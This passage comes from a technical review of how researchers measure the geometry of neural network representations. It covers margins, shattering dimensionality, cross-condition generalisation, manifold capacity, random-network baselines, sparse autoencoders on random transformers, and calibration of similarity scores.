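The task is still solvable even though the components that the random layer needs for it are small. A readout can use a dimension with little variance by giving it a large weight, but a large weight also amplifies noise. The margin, which is the distance from the readout's boundary to the nearest activity pattern, measures how much noise the readout can tolerate. Cho and Saul tested arc-cosine kernels in support vector machines, which find the boundary with the largest margin. In the running example, the kernel's eigenvalues are enough to find that boundary.

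The inner product of two patterns in a wide random layer depends only on which of a, b and context differ between them. This symmetry makes the products a, b, c, ab, ca, cb and cab the eigenfunctions of the kernel. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, proved the general result for networks whose inputs are all +1 or −1. The eigenvalue of a product is its average, over all eight conditions, after multiplying it by the kernel between each condition and the one where a, b and c are all +1. Per hidden unit, the eigenvalues are:

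| Product | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| a, b | 0.281 each |
| c | 0.141 |
| ab | 0.058 |
| ca, cb | 0.031 each |
| cab | 0.003 |

They add up to the total variance, 0.826. As before, a and b account for 68% of it, and the two interactions between context and feature account for about 7%.

Along the axis for a product, each condition sits at plus or minus the square root of that eigenvalue. To obtain a coefficient y for the product in the output, the readout needs a weight of y/√λ. The correct answer, ½(a + b) + ½c(a − b), has coefficients of ½ on a, b and ca and −½ on cb. The squared length of the weight vector is therefore

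‖w‖² = ¼(1/λ_a + 1/λ_b + 1/λ_ca + 1/λ_cb) = ¼(3.56 + 3.56 + 32.55 + 32.55) ≈ 18.06

The interactions make up 7% of the variance but 90% of this sum. The readout gives exactly +1 or −1 for every condition, so all eight patterns lie 1/√18.06, or 0.235, from the boundary. No linear readout has a larger margin, because this weight vector is a weighted sum of the eight patterns, and each pattern's coefficient has the same sign as its answer. Dividing the margin by the square root of the total variance gives 0.26, which can be compared across codes of different overall strength.

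The orthogonal code needs a weight of 1 on each of its two feature axes, so its margin is 1/√2, or 0.71. After the same division, its margin is 0.63, compared with 0.89 for the parallel code. The grid has no positive margin because no linear readout solves the task from it.

These numbers determine how often each code produces errors under noise. If we add Gaussian noise to the hidden activity, equally strong in every direction, with a standard deviation of one fifth of the square root of the total variance, the random layer gives the wrong answer about 10% of the time and the orthogonal code less than 0.1%. More units would help the random layer if every unit has independent noise of the same strength, because the total signal variance grows with the number of units while the noise along the readout direction does not. At the same signal variance per unit, the random layer would need about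 six times as many units to match the orthogonal code.

Moderate compression is enough to match the random layer's normalised margin of 0.26. In the partly compressed geometry from the first section, the margin is (1 − ε)/√(2.5 + 2ε²), where ε is the fraction of the irrelevant feature that survives. It reaches 0.26 at ε = 0.54.

The calculation so far covers a frozen hidden layer. A lazy network also adjusts its hidden weights slightly, which adds the second part of the tangent kernel. With readout weights of variance 1, the share of the two interactions rises from 7% to 12%, and the normalised margin, measured in the space of gradients, rises from 0.26 to 0.31. This fits a more general prediction, which Yang and Salman made from kernel eigenvalues and confirmed in experiments, that training all the layers works better than training only the last one for complex functions and worse for simple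 ones.

The random layer's problem gets much worse as the number of inputs grows. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) considers d binary inputs and a target that is the product of k of them. The product's eigenvalue shrinks as 1/dᵏ, so the squared length of the weight vector grows as dᵏ, and regression with the fixed tangent kernel needs at least on the order of dᵏ examples. A two-layer network that can align its hidden units with the relevant inputs needs a number of examples that grows only as a fixed power of d, times a factor exponential in k.

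All of this assumes a single known task and a linear readout. Johnston and colleagues make neither assumption in arguing that mixed codes are reliable, and the random layer looks much better when codes are judged by how many different tasks they could serve.

### Shattering dimensionality

Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, called balanced dichotomies. Three of these split the conditions by the value of a, b or context, one splits them by the correct answer, and most have no simple name. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines shattering dimensionality as the average accuracy of a linear decoder across all balanced dichotomies. Other researchers count how many of the dichotomies a decoder can learn. The two measures give rather different impressions of the noiseless running example.

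| Geometry | Participation ratio | Normalised margin for the task | Separable dichotomies (of 35) | Average best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2.45 | none | 7 | 0.89 |
| Orthogonal | 2.78 | 0.63 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Parallel | 1.47 | 0.89 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Random layer | 3.73 | 0.26 | 35 | 1.00 |

A linear readout can separate seven dichotomies in the grid: a, b, context and four kinds of majority vote, such as whether at least two of a, b and c are positive. In the orthogonal code, it can separate only context, the answer, and the product of the two. Compression therefore removes more than half of the separable dichotomies, but the participation ratio does not show this loss, because it is higher for the orthogonal code than for the grid.

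Average accuracy can be high even when a code fails to separate most dichotomies. The grid fails to separate 28 dichotomies, four fifths of the total, but the best linear readout still gets seven of the eight conditions right on 24 of them and six right on the other four, so the average is 0.89. An average therefore needs a comparison. Bernardi and colleagues built artificial codes that placed the eight conditions at the corners of a box, and tuned the box's proportions until the codes matched the transfer measured in monkeys. The shattering dimensionality in all three brain areas they recorded was clearly higher than in any of the artificial codes.

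A network can have high shattering dimensionality without having kept its random features. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than four. Training rearranged the hidden layers around these two properties, yet a linear decoder could still learn almost any of the 35 dichotomies from the second hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96.

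The measure also depends on noise. If a layer keeps 1% of the irrelevant feature, a decoder can recover that feature perfectly when there is no noise, but would be close to guessing with even moderate noise. Comparing a noiseless artificial network with a noisy brain recording can therefore mislead unless researchers add comparable noise to the network. A high value also doesn't require many large components. In the monkey recordings, Bernardi and colleagues found times when most dichotomies were decodable even though PCA gave a low dimensionality, because small components can support a decoder if the noise along them is also small.

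### Transfer to conditions left out of training

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures how well a readout works on conditions that were absent from its training, whereas ordinary decoding tests it on new trials from the training conditions. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, give the example of a decoder trained to distinguish red circles from red triangles and then tested on blue ones. The decoder transfers if the four stimuli form a square in activity space, with colour and shape on perpendicular axes, but not if each stimulus has a random position. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random positions.

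In the running example, a natural test is to train a readout in context A and apply it unchanged in context B. The readout can learn either the correct answer or the value of feature a, which are the same in context A but not in context B.

| Geometry | Transfer of the answer | Transfer of feature a |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 50% | 100% |
| Orthogonal | 50% | 50% |
| Parallel | 100% | 50% |
| Random layer | 50% | 100% |

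Together, the two results identify the geometry, except that they do not distinguish the grid from the random layer. Even a highly organised code can transfer at chance. The orthogonal geometry, for example, solves the task with a wide margin, but its answer lies on a different axis in each context.

"Random" has two meanings here, which is why the last row can show good transfer even though random codes are expected to transfer badly. In the codes that Bernardi and colleagues call random, each condition has its own arbitrary position, unrelated to the others. A random layer applies the same random weights to every input, so inputs that share a feature stay similar. Lazy networks are random in this second sense. Their hidden layer can have maximal shattering dimensionality and, at least without noise, perfect transfer of both features at once, because the inputs were already organised by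 feature.

Bernardi and colleagues also discuss this combination. They start with conditions at the corners of a square, where linear readouts of both variables transfer but a linear readout of XOR is impossible. Pushing the corners off the plane makes every dichotomy separable, and both variables still transfer over a wide range of distortions. To measure how much of the original structure remains, they use a parallelism score, the average cosine between the directions that encode a variable under different values of the other variables. They try every way of pairing the conditions and report the highest score. When each pair differs only in a, the score for a is 1 in the grid and about 0.67 in the random layer. For conditions at random positions in a large population, the score is close to zero.

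Stronger nonlinear mixing does destroy transfer. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained a network to encode five variables in as many dimensions as possible while keeping enough information to reconstruct them. The participation ratio rose from 5 to about 190, and only about 4% of the units responded to any one input. A linear classifier trained on half the range of the variables worked well on that half but much worse on the other. They also used a stricter test, in which a linear regression has to predict a variable's value in the untrained half. Some distortions spoil the regression but still leave the points on the correct side of the classifier's boundary.

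The ring shows the same effect with one variable. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* describes a hypothetical classifier trained to separate the top from the bottom on the left half of a ring, then tested on the right half. The classifier transfers if the ring is flat. If the ring bends out of its plane, its effective dimensionality rises and transfer gets worse. But the random layer also has more dimensions than the grid and transfers just as well, so dimensionality alone does not predict transfer. Transfer depends on whether the extra dimensions change the direction that encodes the variable enough to put points on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

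Decoding accuracy can't replace the transfer test, because a variable can be decodable while its CCGP is at chance. In the digit network, every dichotomy was decodable, but only the two trained properties had a CCGP significantly above chance. In one region of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, Bernardi and colleagues decoded context with about 0.9 accuracy just after a stimulus appeared, but the CCGP for context was at chance. Fascianelli and colleagues found that monkeys' current response became decodable slightly before it became abstract.

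CCGP depends on which conditions the analyst leaves out. For the orthogonal code, holding out one condition for each answer, rather than a whole context, raises transfer of the answer from 50% to 100%, because each held-out condition evokes the same activity as a training condition that differs only in the irrelevant feature. Bernardi and colleagues average over all ways of choosing the training and test conditions, which avoids picking a favourable split but can combine successes and failures that have different causes. Reporting transfer between contexts separately is more informative for a context-dependent task.

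Transfer accuracy below chance is also informative. In the artificial population that Wójcik and colleagues built to respond only to the XOR of colour and shape, colour decoders fell below chance when transferred between shapes. Blue predicts a reward for squares, and green predicts one for diamonds, so a decoder trained on squares learns the reward axis and then labels every diamond with the wrong colour. A similar reversal appears in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*. The researchers trained a decoder on neural activity to classify participants' own position as left or right on a screen. When tested on the position of prey, its accuracy was 0.73 for the prey participants had chosen and 0.32 for the prey they had not, both far from the values produced by shuffled labels. The axis for the unchosen prey had the opposite orientation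 to the axis for the participants' own position, so the accuracy of 0.32 reflects a reliable relation between the two codes.

### Manifold capacity

The many inputs in a real category, such as photographs of cats, evoke a cloud of activity patterns, which researchers often call a manifold. A readout has to place the whole cloud on one side of its boundary, and manifold capacity measures how easily it can do so.

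The starting point is a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 about single points. For P points without special alignments in N dimensions, a flat boundary through the origin can separate a fraction

2^(1−P) · Σ C(P − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1

of all two-way labellings, where C(P − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from P − 1. Eight points in four dimensions give (1 + 7 + 21 + 35)/128, which is exactly one half. In large systems the change is abrupt. Almost every labelling is separable when there are fewer than two points per dimension, and almost none when there are more. The capacity of single points is therefore 2.

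Chou and colleagues extend this to clouds by projecting the activity onto n random dimensions, assigning each of the P clouds at random to one of two sides, and checking whether a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two sides. The capacity is approximately P/n at the value of n where half the attempts succeed. Clouds that remain separable in few dimensions have a high capacity. Repeating the projection many times is slow, so in practice they use an average-case formula that a standard optimisation program can evaluate.

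The formula also picks out the points in each cloud that constrain the boundary. Their average is the cloud's effective centre. The manifold radius is roughly their spread around that centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin, and the manifold dimension is roughly the number of directions in which they spread. Capacity then follows the approximation

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/radius²) / dimension

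Clouds with a radius of 1 and a dimension of 10 have a capacity of 0.2. Halving the radius raises the capacity to 0.5, and so does reducing the dimension to 4. In the context-dependent task, inputs that share a context and an answer form a cloud, and the irrelevant feature accounts for much of its spread. Compressing that feature reduces the radius, and eliminating it completely also removes a dimension from the cloud.

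Chou and colleagues tested whether capacity measures how rich a network's training was. They trained two-layer networks to classify Gaussian clouds, varying the output scale as in the lazy-training experiments above. Capacity distinguished the output scales more clearly than test accuracy, relative weight change, or the alignment of either the tangent kernel or the hidden patterns with the labels. It also increased with richness in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Because these tests used output scale as the true measure of richness, they show that capacity tracks output scale but don't show whether it would rank networks correctly when architecture and data also differ.

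Two networks can have the same capacity and still organise their classes differently. The recurrent networks with different starting ranks all reached about the same capacity, but those that began with low-rank connections ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension than those that began with high-rank connections. Measuring only capacity or accuracy would have missed this difference. In VGG-11, the geometry also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. The clouds first contracted, then became more aligned with one another, then moved apart, and finally their centres became even less aligned.

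Capacity measurements also add to the earlier result that the richest training on CIFAR-10 hurt linear readouts for CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on corrupted versions of the original photographs kept improving as training became richer, so the network had not simply become fragile. For the CIFAR-100 classes, capacity fell along with readout accuracy. In VGG-11, the wider spread within each class also became more aligned with the centres of other classes, so a readout for separating two centres also picks up variation within the classes.

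The theory behind these results covers much less than the experiments do. Chou and colleagues proved that capacity rises with richness, and accuracy with capacity, for a two-layer network after a single step of gradient descent. The proof uses the learning rate of that step as the measure of richness, and the readout weights are random and fixed during that step. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that the labels depend on one hidden direction, and that the numbers of inputs, units and training examples all grow to infinity in fixed proportion. The activation function must also have an average output of zero, which excludes an ordinary ReLU. For deeper networks, longer training and transfer to new classes, the evidence for capacity is only experimental.

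## Ruling out structure that random networks also show

All of these measures can show structure in an untrained network. In the running example, a wide random layer matches the grid model almost perfectly, and decoders of both features transfer between contexts. Part of this structure comes from the inputs, which already vary along a and b. The architecture adds more because it limits how a layer can combine its inputs, whatever the weights are. Small samples can also make unrelated layers look similar.

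*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) gives an idea of how much inputs and architecture contribute to similarity between networks. It finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in two networks and counts how many the networks share. Two randomly initialised copies of the same vision model shared 72% to 89% of these neighbours, depending on the architecture, whereas trained and random models shared only 9% to 28%. The gap was smaller for language models, where random copies shared 40% to 80% and trained and random models shared 20% to 40%.

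Agreement between networks is not by itself evidence of learning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained vision models with untrained versions of 79 architectures. The untrained networks also shared structure with one another, but it differed strongly from what the trained models had learned. Trained models with more widely shared structure better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74). Untrained models showed no such relation (r = 0.06).

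### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | Inputs, architecture, starting weights | Structure that existed before training |
| Trained readout on frozen random features | Inputs, architecture, task | Results that need only a learned readout |
| Shuffled labels | Inputs, architecture, training procedure | Changes that training on any labels would cause |
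| Matched covariance | Variances and correlations of the activity | Results that follow from these alone |

The best untrained baseline for a trained network is the same network at initialization. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* compared rich and lazy networks with their own initial weights. The rich networks had moved far from their initial geometry, while the lazy ones had stayed close to theirs and varied mostly because of the random seed. Comparing a lazy network with an untrained network from another seed could therefore make a difference between seeds look like learning.

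One random seed is rarely enough to compare trained and untrained networks. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) measures the size of a directed simplicial complex, a geometric object built from a network's representations. For one small architecture, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than their trained counterparts, and the sizes varied strongly between seeds.

The comparison can also depend on how the analyst processes the data. Some studies have reported that untrained networks match activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than trained ones. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) tried 36 combinations of normalisation and distance measure on one set of brain scans, and which network matched V1 better depended on the combination. In a second dataset with eight participants, the untrained network never matched better under the standard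 normalisation. Part of the explanation is that both networks' RDMs mostly reflected how strongly each image activated the network overall, especially in the untrained one.

The second baseline, a trained readout on frozen random features, matters most for claims about accuracy or decoding. In the running example, a linear readout of the random layer can already separate all 35 balanced dichotomies, so decodability there is not evidence of hidden-layer learning. In the MNIST experiment by Woodworth and colleagues, the evidence for feature learning is the fully trained network's improvement over training only the output layer, not its high accuracy.

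Shuffling the labels breaks the link between inputs and answers but leaves the inputs and training procedure unchanged. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) used this baseline, with varying fractions of shuffled labels, to study how vision networks represent quantities. It links clearer separation of quantities to correct labels and concludes that natural images alone do not account for the effect. Small tasks need many shuffles because a single shuffle can produce a structured task by chance. With eight conditions, four for each answer, a random shuffle reproduces the original task or its exact reverse one time in 35 and produces a rule that depends only on a, b or context three times in 35.

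The matched-covariance baseline consists of random patterns drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activity. It cannot test a claim about the participation ratio, which depends only on the covariance and is therefore the same by design. It is useful for testing structure that the covariance misses, which can include compression of the irrelevant feature. For example, shrinking both features of the grid to 71% of their size makes its covariance identical to that of the orthogonal code, although only the orthogonal code has removed the irrelevant feature. A difference from the Gaussian patterns doesn't prove learning, because the inputs or the ReLU can produce non-Gaussian activity without any training.

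### Low dimensionality in random recurrent networks

Neuroscientists have often taken low-dimensional activity as a sign that a circuit has special organisation. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested whether random wiring would produce it anyway. In their model, the input current hᵢ to neuron i changes as

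dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼrⱼ + fᵢ

where rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, an S-shaped function of its current. The connections Jᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance g²/N. The inputs fᵢ are also random but stay constant, and they stand for the behavioural context. With N = 800 neurons and g = 3, activity fluctuates chaotically unless the inputs are strong enough to suppress it. The network has no task and receives no training.

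The length of the recording turns out to matter a great deal. Cortical activity typically stays correlated with itself for about τ = 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so one movement provides only about ten independent samples. For recordings of length T well above τ, the result of Zhao and colleagues simplifies to

1/D_measured ≈ 1/D_long + τ/T

where D is the participation ratio and D_long is its value in a very long recording. This has the same form as the small-sample bias that Chun and colleagues derived. With T/τ = 10, long-run values of 50 and 200 dimensions come out as 8.3 and 9.5, and even completely independent neurons would give only about 10.

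Zhao and colleagues compared the model with published motor and premotor cortex recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions. For windows longer than τ, the random network's dimensionality was as low as that of the recordings. But all the values the theory allowed at these durations lay within about three dimensions of one another, so the match is not good evidence for random wiring either. The model did not match the recordings in shorter windows, which they attribute to single-neuron details it leaves out. They also advise caution about the exact agreement, because the theory is least reliable for inputs almost strong enough to stop the fluctuations.

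A second comparison used prefrontal recordings over increasing numbers of task blocks, and the random network again came close. This test is looser because it assumes that each block contains two contexts, and because the experimenters had counted the components needed to reach 80% of the variance instead of computing a participation ratio.

They propose measurements that would better separate random from structured circuits. The simplest is to record for longer and report τ and the dimensionality at several window lengths. Another is to increase the input to the circuit, for example by stimulating neurons with light. As the input increases, the long-run dimensionality of the random network's fluctuations first rises to about 50% above its value without input, then falls. Experimenters could also average the activity in each of many contexts and count the dimensions these averages span. The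 predicted number follows the formula above, with the number of contexts in place of T/τ.

The most relevant proposal for context-dependent tasks compares the directions of the fluctuations in two contexts. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the neurons in the two contexts, the orientation similarity is

Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(Tr(Σ₁²) · Tr(Σ₂²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Like linear CKA, this is the cosine of the angle between two matrices, but the matrices here relate neurons instead of inputs. In the random network, it falls towards the value for randomly oriented fluctuations as the inputs get stronger, even when the inputs in the two contexts have a correlation of about 0.95. A slower fall in a real circuit would suggest connections that keep the correlations stable. The similarity between average responses is a weaker test, because it stays close to the similarity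 of the inputs and depends mainly on single neurons.

This result also affects how to interpret separate subspaces for separate contexts, because a random network's fluctuations can lie in different directions in two contexts even if the network hasn't learned to separate them. However, the prediction is about fluctuations under constant input, not responses to features such as a and b.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

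A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activity through a very wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers call the hidden units latents and hope that each one corresponds to a recognisable feature that the original network represents, such as mentions of a place or a legal term.

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions with Gaussian noise in place of the weights. The noise had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, to preserve the scale of the weights. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent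 each token (a word or word piece) at the input. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per autoencoder. For each latent, a language model wrote a short description of the text that activated it most. A language model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse. Across models, noise at the trained scale usually gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did. An untrained copy can therefore also differ from a trained network just because its weights have a different overall size.

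The entropy of each latent's activation over tokens did separate the trained models from the random ones. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random models and did not rise there, because many of their latents responded to one word, such as "small" or "tasks". Such latents are easy to describe, which explains their high scores. The control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone does not identify a trained model. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

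Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random baselines scored close to normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

Learning the directions still helps. The strongest baseline let each latent's direction move as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed above 0.8. Such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its start, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance that one type of autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores for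 another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The concept test was the only one whose scores hardly changed. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### A geometric difference between trained and random models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, did find a difference in how the latents' directions are arranged. A sparse autoencoder is an overcomplete code: it has more latents than the model's activity has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. As a result, a linear readout of one feature also picks up some of the others. This interference is called cross-talk.

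Each of the F features has a leverage h between 0 and 1, which measures how distinct its direction is from the rest. In d dimensions the leverages add up to d. A readout of one feature has squared cross-talk of at least 1/h − 1, and the sum of this bound over all features is smallest when the leverages are equal. Borobia and colleagues divide the actual sum by its smallest possible value, so a ratio of 1 means that the features share the space evenly.

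For example, three directions in a plane that are 120 degrees apart each have a leverage of ⅔ and a cross-talk of ½, and the ratio is 1. If two of the directions coincide and the third is perpendicular to them, the leverages are ½, ½ and 1, and the cross-talk values are 1, 1 and 0. The total cross-talk is then 2 instead of 1.5, and the ratio is 1.33.

Random directions also share the space almost evenly. Seven random codes had ratios of 1.0000 to 1.0005. A ratio close to 1 is therefore not evidence of learning, although researchers have interpreted it that way. Forty released sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and the rest from layers of a language model, had ratios of 1.0055 to 1.2018.

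Fitting an autoencoder could itself make the leverages uneven. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used autoencoders that another group had fitted, with the same data and training recipe, to the small language model SmolLM2-135M and to a randomly initialised copy of it. The ratios were 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random copy and higher in all ten layers of the trained model, where the lowest was 1.0105. Fitting therefore explains some of the unevenness, but not the trained model's higher ratios. The lowest ratio among the forty released sets, 1.0055, falls within the random copy's range, so comparing it with random directions alone would not show that training the model produced it.

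The evidence comes from a single pair of models. A higher ratio means more cross-talk under the best linear readout, not a better code. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that features are distinguishable, because a code that repeats the same perpendicular axes several times also has a ratio of 1, and no readout can separate the copies.

### Calibrating similarity scores

Similarity scores between networks must be compared with the scores expected by chance. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested whether similarity still increases with capability after chance agreement is removed.

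The small-sample bias of linear CKA can be large. If two unrelated layers both have Gaussian activity and a participation ratio of D, their linear CKA on n inputs averages about

D / (n + D)

With D = 100, the similarity expected by chance is 0.09 for 1,024 inputs but 0.5 for 100 inputs. Wider layers can have a larger D, which alone can make them look more similar. The overlap expected by chance between sets of k nearest neighbours does not depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

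Deeper networks have a second advantage when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, as they often do. More layers mean more comparisons, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of a few.

The calibration removes both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that a photograph no longer lines up with its own caption. With 200 shuffles, the real score joins the 200 shuffled ones in a ranked list, and the 191st value from the bottom becomes the threshold t for a 5% test. The calibrated score is

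(score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the real score does not exceed t. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if it is 0.5. When the final result is a maximum over layers, each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once, followed by the same search for the maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

The test used 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall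 geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast mixes up whether a measure is local or global with whether it compares distances. Its test connects all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible tree of links and counts the links that two models share. This measure is global but does not compare the links' lengths. It also tended to rise with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

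They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 39%, neighbour overlap kept 39.2% of its original value and tree overlap kept 34.9%. A stricter rule lowers the scores automatically, so it is more informative that their increase with capability also weakened. Shared relations between inputs remained after calibration at both scales, but agreement on distances was much weaker. RDMs and CKA compare distances, so they can miss relations that models share.

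Passing this test does not show that training produced the similarity. Two untrained copies of a vision model that share 83% of their nearest neighbours would pass easily, because shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from feeding the same images through the same architecture.

### How to show that training produced a structure

1. Choose the inputs, the layer and the measure in advance, and state what training should change.
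2. Run the same analysis on the network's own starting weights, over several seeds. Repeat it with random weights at the trained scale and with other reasonable normalisations.
3. For a claim about accuracy or decoding, train the same readout on a frozen random layer of equal width, with equal noise.
4. Train copies of the network on many different shuffles of the labels.
5. For a claim that goes beyond variances and correlations, compare the activity with Gaussian patterns that have the same covariance.
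6. For a claim about similarity between networks, calibrate the final score, including any search over layers, and then compare it with the score for untrained pairs.

In the context-dependent task, a suitable measure of compression is the squared distance caused by the irrelevant feature divided by that caused by the relevant one. Both squared distances are 1.49 in a wide random layer, so the ratio is 1 before training. A narrow layer may respond more to a than to b by chance, which lowers the ratio in context A and raises it in context B. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over both contexts largely cancels this difference. Shuffled labels make neither feature more relevant on average, so networks trained on them should also have a mean logarithm near zero. If the mean logarithm is clearly below zero in networks trained on the real task but not in either baseline, training on the real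 task has compressed the irrelevant feature.

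## What distances between activity patterns leave out

The geometry of a hidden layer can be misleading about how the network reaches its answers, even when the layer passes every baseline test. Distances between activity patterns depend on how much the activity varies in each direction, but the network's output also depends on the readout weights.

Let λₖ be the variance of the hidden activity along its k-th principal direction and wₖ the readout's weight on that direction. Over random pairs of conditions,

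average squared distance = 2(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

variance of the output = w₁²λ₁ + w₂²λ₂ + …

RSA, CKA and PCA therefore count a direction by its variance alone. But its effect on the output also depends on its output weight, so a low-variance direction can have a large effect and a high-variance one can have none. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) makes the same point about language models. This would matter little if training gave each direction variance in proportion to how much the network uses it, so the argument also depends on evidence that training doesn't do this.

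The random layer from the running example shows how far apart variance and use can be. The interactions context × a and context × b hold about 7% of its variance, but with the widest-margin readout they produce half the variance of the output. The context axis holds more than twice as much variance as those interactions and produces none of the output, because the correct answer has no term for context alone. Deleting directions from the layer makes the mismatch plain:

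| Deleted from the hidden layer | Correlation of squared distances with the original | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Context axis | 0.91 | None |
| Context × a and context × b | 0.995 | Zero whenever the features disagree |

RSA barely detects the deletion that ruins performance on the task. A new readout could not repair the damage, since even the best one would get one of the eight cases wrong.

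The mismatch also explains why the grid could be the best-fitting model for the lazy networks of Flesch and colleagues, even though no linear readout can solve the task from a grid.

### Easy and early-learned features take up more variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether trained networks give equal variance to features they use equally. In their simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. One output gave the value of a single input (the easy feature), and the other indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). Both outputs were linear readouts of the last hidden layer, and both were perfectly accurate on new inputs.

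*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. In the 2024 experiments, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect with only the two largest principal components, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four.

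RSA magnifies this imbalance. If a binary feature lies along one axis with variance λ, it adds 4λ to the squared distance between any two conditions that differ in it, so the variance it adds to the entries of the RDM is proportional to λ². A feature with ten times the variance of another therefore has a hundred times the influence on a Pearson correlation between RDMs.

Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features. Surprisingly, two networks that had both learned whether sums of inputs were odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that had learned only single inputs. Euclidean and cosine distances gave much the same result.

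Learning order explains part of the bias, since training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these methods produce different intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its inputs. The 5% is therefore an underestimate of how much of the layer's activity goes into computing the hard feature.

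The bias can change direction, so no fixed correction would undo it. Among equally difficult features, those present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than those present in half. Convolutional networks without skip connections favoured colour, the easiest feature, but ResNets trained on the same pictures of single objects favoured shape, the hardest. With one common optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching units off during training), the hard feature took up slightly more variance than the easy one.

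In the context-dependent task, a and b are equally difficult and equally common, so the bias should not favour either, but it should make their interactions with context look minor. In experiments with features such as colour and motion, one feature may be easier, and it can then seem compressed when the other takes up more variance. The averaged log ratio from the previous section corrects for this if the difference is the same in both contexts.

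### Variance and use in larger networks

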